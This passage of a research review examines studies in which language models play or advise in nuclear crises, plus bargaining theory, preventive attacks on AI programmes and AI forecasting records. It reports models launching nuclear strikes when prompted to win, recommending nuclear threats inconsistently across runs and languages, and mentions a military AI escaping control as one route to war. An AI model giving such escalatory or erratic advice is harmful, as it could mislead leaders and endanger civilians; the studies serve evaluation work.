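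The figure for tactical nuclear use may overstate how often a model decided to fire a nuclear weapon. It appears to count every action rated 450 or higher on the escalation ladder, including two that are only threats: a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a final warning (950). Payne's totals also include actions that an accident made more escalatory than the model had chosen.

Accidents matter most in the three cases of all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in another, but accidents turned both into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a scenario whose prompt said that the side that struck first would probably survive. Some of the paper's footnotes say that GPT-5.2 also chose it, which contradicts the main text.

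The 86 per cent figure often quoted for unintended escalation is the share of games (18 of 21) in which the program imposed at least one accident. Games averaged roughly 13 nuclear-level actions. If each action had a 15 per cent chance of an accident, about 88 per cent of games of that length would have at least one. If the chance were half as high, about 64 per cent would. The 86 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on the odds Payne chose and does not estimate how often AI would cause unintended escalation in a real crisis.

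### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues at the research organisation CSIS and the contractor Scale AI asked models single questions instead of having them play long games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state faces a crisis or conflict, and the model recommends one of five responses: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force or using nuclear force. The other 75 concern arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

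The researchers made 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries into the scenarios and adding sentences that changed the framing. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model. If leaders come to rely on such tools, the advice to threaten could be the bigger problem, because it is more frequent and a threat can frighten an adversary into striking first.

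The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers were all the same for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. This figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of these prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once has a 20 per cent chance of getting that advice, and won't know that a second attempt would probably have produced something different. Another official who already favours a threat could ask five times and have a 67 per cent chance of getting that advice at least once.

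Some of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, and a lower setting would probably have made the answers more consistent. But consistent answers are not necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and most often chose not to escalate, yet it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers.

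The advice also depended on which country the models were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Claude was an exception, recommending these options more often for France and Pakistan than for North Korea. The scenarios were otherwise identical, but the differences may not reflect prejudice. A good adviser would know, for example, that Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

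An earlier benchmark by Jensen and others seems to show the opposite. According to Elbaum and Panter, models in that benchmark were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Both results could be right if models playing the United States are more willing to recommend conventional force but less willing to recommend nuclear threats, though neither benchmark tested this.

Models that showed restraint in a crisis did not always show it on other questions. Gemini declined to cooperate on arms control in 69 per cent of answers. Asked how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme, all eight models most often chose the middle of three levels. DeepSeek chose the highest level in 9 per cent of answers and Claude in fewer than 1 per cent.

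### Reasoning in Japanese

The language a model reasons in can also change its advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In the scenario, the model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. Nine rounds have already taken place, and the model decides only the final one. Alpha has armed its nuclear weapons, while Beta has none and cannot retaliate. The prompt includes the leadership's expectation that the model will "WIN" but does not mention civilians or morality.

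In one version, Alpha already controls 55 per cent of the oranium and Beta only 10, so a nuclear strike is unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched one in 40 per cent of English runs, but never in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When Alpha was losing badly, the language made little difference, and it launched in 97 per cent of English runs and 90 per cent of Japanese ones.

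To test whether the language of the prompt or of the reasoning was responsible, Touchent told the model which language to reason in. In the version where Alpha was far ahead, Claude Sonnet, given an English prompt, launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched in 80 per cent. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. But telling the model to analyse the problem in English had itself raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent, a change about as large as the difference between reasoning in English and in Japanese.

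Touchent attributes the effect to the memory of the atomic bombings in Japanese texts, which include everyday words for people, pianos and trams that survived them. This is plausible but hard to confirm. The Japanese word for "Hiroshima" appears only once in 8,646 records of the models' reasoning. French also cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate to zero when Alpha was far ahead, but raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 53 to 100 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, so differences in wording might explain part of the effect, but they cannot explain the result with the English prompt.

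The effect was also limited to four of the nine models. All three Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more restrained in Japanese, at least in some versions. The other five mostly launched regardless of language.

If the pattern holds outside a game, two allies could ask one model about the same crisis in different languages and get different advice. They might not notice, because some models reason in text that users never see.

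### Why the studies disagree

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in all of Touchent's English runs. In Payne's games, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all of its appearances with a deadline and in one of its six without. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. Because the studies tested the same model, most of the difference between these results must come from how the researchers designed their tests.

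Some of the gap arises because each game gave the models many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games averaged 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across the two sides. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, there would be a 47 per cent chance of at least one use in a game. A chance of about 9 per cent at each decision would raise that to 95 per cent. The actual decisions were not independent, since one side's escalation often provoked the other's.

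The consequences of a strike also differed. In Touchent's game, Alpha could destroy Beta without losing anything. In Payne's games, nuclear combat weakened both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A strike could therefore be a good move in either game even though it would be catastrophic in reality. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues had no score to maximise.

The options researchers offered also affected the models' choices. Only one of the five options in the benchmark was peaceful, and a model choosing at random would have picked a nuclear threat or strike 40 per cent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all their topics, models that rejected the list often combined options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A list without "None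 of the above" could make an AI adviser look more aggressive than it would be in conversation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that escalation depends most on the goal a model is given. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their wargame, language models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute and could describe any move. The states found ways to avoid war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

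They ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best. Unlike Payne, they used free-form moves and set no goal, and they do not know which difference kept the early games calm. They propose testing the two separately with a single model and a few hundred runs, which would cost little compared with most research on nuclear war.

Another possible explanation is the models' training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that relatively little has been written about how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. This could explain why models escalate so readily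 when a game rewards it, but not why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently in three studies, since its training was the same in all of them.

Instructions can also make models more restrained. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of Rivera's study with a small model from the French company Mistral. They added fewer than 50 words telling it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, and its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Across ten simulations, nuclear actions fell from about six to none. Lowering the temperature from 1 to almost zero reduced the score by 48 per cent.

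Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, which is too little evidence for their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They also measured only escalation, not whether countries achieved their aims, so a model that surrendered to every demand would have scored very well. Still, their result is further evidence that a few words in a prompt can matter as much as a government's choice of model.

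Other researchers have changed what the tests measure. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapts Rivera's method to score legal and moral risks. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) has eight models take turns playing the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland, and records whether each action breaks a legal or political norm. An escalation score alone would not show when a model keeps the peace by helping a strong state coerce its ally.

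### From playing a leader to advising one

None of the three 2026 studies gave its scenarios to people, so it is unclear whether a model that recommends nuclear threats in 20 per cent of answers is more or less hawkish than a typical adviser. People can also give alarming answers to invented crises, as Slovic and Lin's survey experiment about a nuclear strike on Iran showed. But no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so survey answers are a poor guide to what a president would do.

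Jensen and colleagues left out a human comparison because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group of them. Measuring that disagreement would help readers interpret a model that changes its answer from one run to the next. If 100 experienced officials split almost evenly on a scenario, the model's inconsistency may reflect a hard choice, but if 95 of them agreed, it would look like a serious fault.

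Some results are useful even without human answers to compare them with. The advice Belmar's leader gets should not depend on whether she asks in English or Japanese, or on Monday or Tuesday if nothing has changed in between. A model whose advice does vary in these ways is unreliable, however people would have answered. Comparisons between conditions within one study are therefore more useful than overall rates of nuclear use.

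A leader's choice of words is harder to assess, because it can change the task. If Belmar's leader asks how to avoid a war over the island, the model has a different goal than if she asks how to end the blockade on her terms. A good human adviser would also answer these questions differently, but might ask whether she really wants to end the blockade on her terms whatever the consequences. None of these tests measured how often a model would ask that.

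Most of the tests also make the model's choice final. In practice, people could reject an AI adviser's recommendation, and experiments on officers and cadets suggest that they often would if they could check it. Panda and Reddie argue that, for this reason, we can learn little from games between models about how a nuclear war between human leaders would unfold. League and Dawson agree, but they expect people and AI to make future decisions together, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying for its own sake.

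League and Dawson also found that models playing Napoleonic wargames always had France invade Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models seemed to be reproducing the historical record. A leader who asks a model about a new kind of crisis might therefore get an answer that fits an old one. Running the same model a thousand times would only repeat the error.

No published test of this kind is known to cover GPT-6, the Claude 5 models or Gemini 4. The most recent models in these studies are Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Touchent tested in March 2026. Newer models may be more restrained, or better at finding reasons to strike. Payne has published his code, and Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios, so other researchers could repeat both tests on the current models. They would also need to add new scenarios, because the current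 models may have been trained on the old ones.

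## Could AI change the incentives for war, and why do sceptics doubt it?

AI could make war more or less likely by changing what each government expects to gain from fighting, even if no leader asks a model for advice. Sceptics accept this but doubt the effect would be large enough to start a major war.

### Why a deal usually exists

Political scientists often treat war as a failure of bargaining. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments sometimes fight when they could agree beforehand on the division they expect a war to produce and avoid the loss of lives and property.

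Suppose the waters around the disputed island are worth 1 to Belmar and 1 to Orsia, the winner of a war would take all of them, and each side would lose 0.10 in the fighting. If both believe the odds are even, each expects 0.50 minus 0.10, or 0.40, from a war. Both would therefore accept any split between 40–60 and 60–40 instead of fighting. This range is 0.20 wide, the sum of the two sides' losses in the fighting.

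Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach such a deal. They may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Or one may be unable to make a promise the other can trust.

Powell (2006) argues that when countries fight over a prize nobody can divide, the underlying problem is also trust. Belmar and Orsia could draw lots for the island, with each side's chance set to the odds they expect in a war, if they trusted the loser to hand it over.

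### When both sides expect to win

Now suppose each government has an AI system that simulates the war and secretly estimates its own side's chance of winning at 0.65. Each government then expects 0.55 from fighting and will accept no less in a settlement. The two demands add up to 1.10, but there is only 1 to divide, so no settlement satisfies both. At least one system must be wrong, because the two sides' true chances of winning cannot add up to more than 1.

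With these costs, overconfidence rules out a deal only when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.20, for instance when each puts its chance above 0.60.

The governments could compare simulations to look for the mistake, but Belmar's estimate may depend on a flaw in Orsia's air-defence software that Orsia would fix as soon as it learned of it. Orsia also knows that Belmar has a reason to exaggerate. AI makes the disagreement harder to resolve because, as Peter Singer points out in his essay for AI Frontiers, a rival can count ships and warheads but has no comparable way to measure AI capability.

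In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that this uncertainty is the main danger on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of tasks. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got. Miles Brundage replies that speed itself is dangerous, because it leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety.

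AI could also make governments less confident. In another chapter, Fearon suggests that if each side can break into the other's military networks, neither can be sure its own systems will work when needed. If that doubt lowered each side's estimate from 0.65 to 0.55, each would demand 0.45 and a deal would be possible again.

### A promise nobody can trust

Two governments can also fight when they agree about the odds. Suppose both know the odds are even today, but in a year Orsia's AI programme will raise its chance of winning to 0.90. Suppose also that the waters will be valuable for 20 years, so this year accounts for 5 per cent of their worth.

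If Belmar fights now, it expects 0.40. If it waits, Orsia will accept no less than 0.80 of the remaining 95 per cent, which leaves Belmar at most 0.19. Even if Orsia let Belmar have this year's entire 5 per cent, Belmar's total would be 0.24, less than it expects from fighting now.

Orsia would promise Belmar a permanent share of 0.45, because it would keep 0.55 and expects only 0.40 from a war now. But next year Orsia could break the promise, and Belmar would be too weak to enforce it. So Belmar does better by attacking now. This is preventive war, in which a state fights because it expects to be weaker later. It differs from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

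*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it, mainly because states cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain.

The argument depends on a large and fairly certain shift in power. If Orsia offers the most generous terms it would accept rather than fight, Belmar gains by attacking only if it expects Orsia's chance of winning to rise above about 0.73. Doubt about the technology also weakens the case for attacking. If Belmar thinks the programme is as likely to achieve nothing as to raise Orsia's chance to 0.90, waiting could be worth up to 0.43, slightly more than war. If Orsia is likely to bargain harder than this, a smaller or less certain shift could be enough to make attacking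 worthwhile.

Leaders' expectations therefore matter a great deal. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study what could push states towards such a war. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer to whether the race makes war more likely: "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who wrote a chapter for Kreps and colleagues, likewise thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close it is.

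### Attacking the programme itself

Belmar might limit its attack to Orsia's AI programme. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets, and missiles, hacking, sabotage and assassination among the methods. States have attacked nuclear programmes in similar ways, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep the peace, since a state would hesitate to race ahead if it expected rivals to wreck its project. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats their view as an example of hype about military AI.

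*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* raises practical objections to threatening an attack on a rival's AI programme, which are also good reasons not to carry one out. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

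China might not want to stop American progress towards AGI. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let the Americans get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case it would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them.

Limited sabotage is more plausible than a campaign of air strikes. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) first models the race as a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. The two countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Rivals who expect to meet again have more reason for restraint, though a cyber attack on a data centre could still escalate. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which players decide whether to escalate,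 but RAND has so far reported only initial observations from early plays.

A state can also reduce its own temptation to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the AI race. If such measures kept Orsia's future chance of winning at, say, 0.65, Belmar would have much less reason to fight now.

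### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed state would fear losing its ability to retaliate more than any other shift in power. Missile submarines and truck-mounted launchers survive because an enemy cannot find them, and AI is good at picking out a few objects in huge amounts of sensor data. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) quotes a warning that a system for tracking launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". The same experts thought a system that nearly worked might be more dangerous than one that already did.

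Destroying every weapon in one strike would be extremely hard. Suppose Orsia has 100 launchers and AI gives Belmar a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the failures are independent, Belmar has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. If the chance for each launcher is 95 per cent, the chance of destroying them all falls to 0.6 per cent.

Fearon adds that nobody could trust even these probabilities. A real attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps, and no state could rehearse it against the actual enemy. The defender could also add decoys, keep bombers in the air, or hide weapons in new places. He mentions a suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal if the oceans ever became transparent. RAND researchers reached a similar view of warfare in general, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could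 Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They expect AI to get better at finding armed forces, but also to help them run sophisticated deceptions.

For these reasons, Fearon doubts that even a huge lead in AI would let one state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of that of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. In the bargaining example, too, if each side's losses from war would equal at least half the value of the prize, there is a settlement both would accept, even if both are certain they would win.

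Nuclear states can still miscalculate which of them will back down. Fearon compares a crisis between them to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about each side's fear of the other in an intense crisis.

The figures used earlier to explain crisis stability show how AI could increase that fear. Belmar lost 100 if Orsia struck first and 60 if Belmar did. Suppose AI finds enough of Orsia's launchers to cut Belmar's loss from striking first to 25. Belmar then does better to strike once the chance of an Orsian attack passes 25 per cent, instead of 60. Even at the intelligence service's estimate of 30 per cent, Belmar would now do better to attack, although its view of Orsia's intentions has not changed. If Orsia suspects that Belmar can find its launchers, it also has more reason to fire first.

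### Six routes to war, and RAND's doubts

Zachary Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, considered a wider range of dangers in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). RAND lists their six hypotheses:

- AI gives a state such a large military or economic advantage that its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- A state attacks to prevent a rival from gaining such an advantage.
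- AI lowers the human and material costs of war, so aggression looks easier.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders start a foreign war to deflect public anger.
- A military AI system acts by accident or escapes control, and starts or worsens a crisis.
- Decision-support systems give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice.

Lowering the cost of war would narrow the range of possible deals. If uncrewed weapons cut each side's cost from 0.10 to 0.02, the range would shrink from 0.20 to 0.04. Belmar and Orsia could still settle if they agreed on each side's chance of winning, but no deal would be possible if each put its own chance above 0.52. A leader who hoped a war would save her from unrest at home might give less weight to its costs, with a similar effect.

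There is little evidence on how uncrewed weapons change leaders' incentives for war. According to RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), earlier research suggests that these weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but the effect remains unclear. Uncrewed weapons also help defenders. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence, because attackers have to cross ground under better-aimed fire.

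Burdette and colleagues conclude that none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression. Institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. Mueller also thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Even a government enraged by a deadly accident still has to decide to fight.

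But AI could weaken some of these restraints. Human oversight is less useful if nobody has time to check a report, and nuclear deterrence is less reassuring if leaders fear losing their launchers. RAND's confidence also rests on history that almost entirely predates modern AI. The evidence for alarm is limited too. CSIS notes that claims about AI undermining deterrence rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and illustrative wargames.

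RAND's conclusion is also limited to major wars. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize less important territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

### The case that politics will decide

Singer's June 2026 essay goes further and predicts that AI will not start a nuclear war. He argues that heads of government have too much confidence in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

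He also sees little military need for AI in these decisions. Armed forces want it to repeatedly find and hit moving targets, while nuclear targets are usually large and chosen in advance. There are no past nuclear wars to train a system on, and an enemy could manipulate the data it received.

This argument is persuasive about delegating decisions to AI but less so about asking it for advice. Singer thought it very unlikely that a leader weighing a nuclear strike would even consult an AI. Less than four months later, *TIME* reported that Trump had asked Grok how Venezuelans would react to Maduro's capture. That was a much smaller decision, but a president who is used to asking a chatbot may also ask it about a bigger one.

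Singer does think AI is making *people* more likely to start a nuclear war, partly by intensifying arms races. A country can fall behind in an arms race without being defeated. Between 1908 and 1912, Germany launched 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain but remained a serious naval rival, and China now deters the United States with about 16 per cent as many nuclear warheads. Yet policymakers seem to regard second place in AI as total defeat. That belief would lead Belmar to attack before Orsia's programme was ready.

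Singer also worries that leaders will misjudge a new technology. Before the First World War, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief helped to hasten the war, but both turned out to favour the defender. He hears similar claims today that AI favours whoever strikes first.

He also warns about manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI for guidance. They can avoid sensors until late in their flight, which could leave leaders less than ten minutes to respond. Singer therefore agrees with many of the people he criticises on how AI could contribute to a nuclear war, though he rejects the idea that it would make the decision.

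### A small push in a close crisis

AI could be a minor cause of a war and still make the difference between war and peace. Suppose it raises each side's estimate of its own chance of winning by 0.03. If both estimates started at 0.50, a deal is still possible. If they started at 0.58, the two sides' combined demands rise from 0.96 to 1.02, which is more than the whole of what they are disputing, so no deal is possible. The war would still be about the island, but the two sides could have settled without AI.

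Almost anything could have the same effect in a crisis that close, including a minister's lack of sleep. AI could also prevent a war by lowering both estimates from 0.61 to 0.58. Nobody has measured whether AI pushes leaders towards war more often, or harder, than it holds them back, or how many crises are close enough for a small push to matter. Researchers would need to know both to show that AI makes war more likely overall.

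The false report about the Chinese ship is the closest case to a real example. Biddle sees it as a much more concrete danger than the rogue AI that worries the technology industry. AI was central to the planned boarding, since the Americans had no other known reason to seize the ship. Human oversight, one of the restraints RAND relies on, stopped the operation, but only after aircraft were in the air.

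If the boarding had gone ahead, leaders in Beijing and Washington would still have had to decide whether to escalate, as RAND and Singer would expect. They might well have settled the matter with protests and an apology. But if the same mistake had happened during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, when both governments were already close to fighting, it could have started a war.

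## Could AI improve judgement in a crisis?

Leaders have started disastrous wars on human advice alone, so even an AI adviser that wasn't very good could be an improvement. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on short-term questions about world events. Nobody has shown that AI does as well on the questions a leader asks in a crisis, such as how an adversary will respond if the leader sends warships.

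### Options, pictures and sleep

The philosopher Karina Vold sets out three ways AI could help senior commanders advise on going to war, though she calls herself a devil's advocate and stops short of recommending its use. She starts from the premise that commanders rely heavily on intuition, especially when time is short, and she wants AI to sharpen it.

One proposal is to use AI to narrow and rank the options. An American army handbook tells commanders who are short of time to develop fewer plans, or even just one, and they often choose which by intuition. Vold suggests that software could compare many plans against the terrain, the weather, both sides' forces and the risk to civilians. Belmar's staff might have time to work out only the escort plan in detail, but with a rough comparison of 20 plans they could find two others worth considering. However, most of the information Vold would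 use describes ground and equipment, and Belmar's hardest task is working out what Orsia wants.

Vold also thinks AI could help commanders picture a situation, for instance by drawing diagrams. She cites research showing that people learn how something works more easily from diagrams that highlight its structure. A leader who has never commanded a ship could learn more from a map of the escorts' route and the range of Orsia's missiles than from two pages of text, but the map would be just as persuasive if the missile positions were out of date.

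Her last proposal concerns fatigue and emotion. On 12 September 2001, a news report described the advisers crowded into the White House Situation Room as puffy-eyed from lack of sleep. Wearable devices could track sleep and heart rate, and software could look for signs of stress in what people write. This may be the safest of her three proposals, because it doesn't require forecasting the enemy's behaviour and anyone can check whether the leader has been awake for 30 hours. But the leader may ignore the warning, and Orsia's spies would want the data.

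Vold argues that all this is technically feasible but cites no test of it in decisions about going to war. The best evidence that AI could improve those decisions comes from forecasting.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised the term "superforecasters" for people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. His Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares their accuracy with that of AI systems. As Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, perfect foresight scores 100 and answering "50 per cent" to everything scores 50. In October 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI system 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. General language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

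A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to every event that later happened and a 31.1 per cent chance to every event that did not. Even the best forecasters are therefore far from certain about most events.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering newer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, adds in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It also says few of the questions resemble the new geopolitical problems its clients bring.

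Some of the systems' apparent skill may come from copying prediction markets. ForecastBench takes many of its questions from these markets and shows the systems the current market price, which is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had reliably beaten that price. Belmar's leader would have no market price for a plan that only six people know about.

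Contests in which people and AI answer the same questions at the same time provide better evidence. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by about 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

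A government that bought an AI forecaster might not get that performance. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team trailed the professionals by 12 points. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that models' forecasting ability varies greatly with the subject and wording of the question.

### Forecasting the war with Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on a real decision to go to war. They gave the models the news available at 11 moments in the early stages of the war with Iran, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The war began after the models' training ended, so the models could not answer from memory.

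On the eve of the attack, the models' answers generally indicated that war was close. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the American build-up had become "a trap of Trump's own making", because withdrawing such a large force without major concessions would damage his credibility. But when asked whether Washington might prioritise sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave much more weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. A leader using either model could have been more or less worried depending on which question she asked.

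Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals between several countries, which is discouraging for anyone who wants help judging an adversary's intentions. The test was also imperfect. The researchers chose the moments in hindsight, partly by asking five people in the Middle East what they remembered most vividly, so a forecaster who always expected escalation might have done well. One answer attributed to 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's leader, which the researchers' own timeline dates to 3 March, so that answer may have drawn on later news. No human forecasters answered the same questions.

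### The record of conflict-forecasting systems

Specialised systems have forecast armed conflict for years, mostly to help governments and aid agencies prepare. One of the best known is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). According to PRIO (2025), it correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries for 2023 and seven for 2024.

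This is less impressive than it sounds. Wars tend to continue, so someone who copied the previous year's list would also get many names right. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compared VIEWS and a newer model with a forecast that nothing would change. Both clearly beat that forecast on most measures, but not on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast and what happened. The newer model used only the pattern of past violence, without political or economic data, and still beat an earlier version of VIEWS on the main measure.

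New wars are much harder to predict. VIEWS's forecast of the ten deadliest countries in 2026 included Ukraine, Sudan and Burkina Faso, but not Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked that February. VIEWS estimates deaths from each country's past record and conditions, and does not predict presidents' decisions.

Mueller and Rauh (2021) found in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that almost 90 per cent of conflict outbreaks came within two years of earlier fighting. They counted any month with a battle-related death as conflict, so most of their cases are far smaller than a war between states. In countries that had been at peace for more than ten years, the risk of an outbreak was only about 0.2 per cent a month. If a system correctly identified one of these countries as having ten times the usual risk, that risk would still be only 2 per cent a month.

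This is why a system can rank places well and still raise mostly false alarms. In *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), a model had a 93 per cent chance of ranking a randomly chosen case of conflict above a randomly chosen case of peace. But its average precision, which measures the share of flagged places that see conflict, was only 27 per cent. If 10 of 1,000 districts were about to see fighting, a model this accurate at ranking would place an average of about 70 peaceful districts above each of the ten.

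Forecasts can also be too broad to act on. For the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 map squares. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that only seven squares reached that level.

The attacks predicted by Raven Sentry, the American tool used against the Taliban, were easier to predict in one respect, because attacks in Afghanistan were frequent. The tool combined data on past attacks with weather, calendar events and other unclassified data. Thomas Spahr, an American army colonel, wrote in 2024 that by October 2020 it was 70 per cent accurate, about as accurate as human analysts, and much faster. The figure apparently meant that when the tool gave its strongest warnings, with a stated probability of 80 to 90 per cent, an attack followed 70 per cent of the time. That is useful to a base commander deciding whether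 to double the guard, though it also means the stated probabilities were too high. The figure doesn't show how many attacks the tool missed, or how well it would predict an attack by an enemy that had not attacked for decades.

Even a weak warning can be useful if the response is easy and safe. With the made-up losses used earlier, Belmar had reason to strike first only if the chance of an Orsian attack passed 60 per cent, but a call to Orsia's foreign minister makes sense at 2 per cent. The best use of conflict forecasts may therefore be to prompt phone calls and extra reconnaissance long before anyone considers force.

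### What happens if we act?

A leader in a crisis needs to know how each option would change what happens next. Forecasters call this a conditional question. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there still thought AI was worse at these questions than the top superforecasters.

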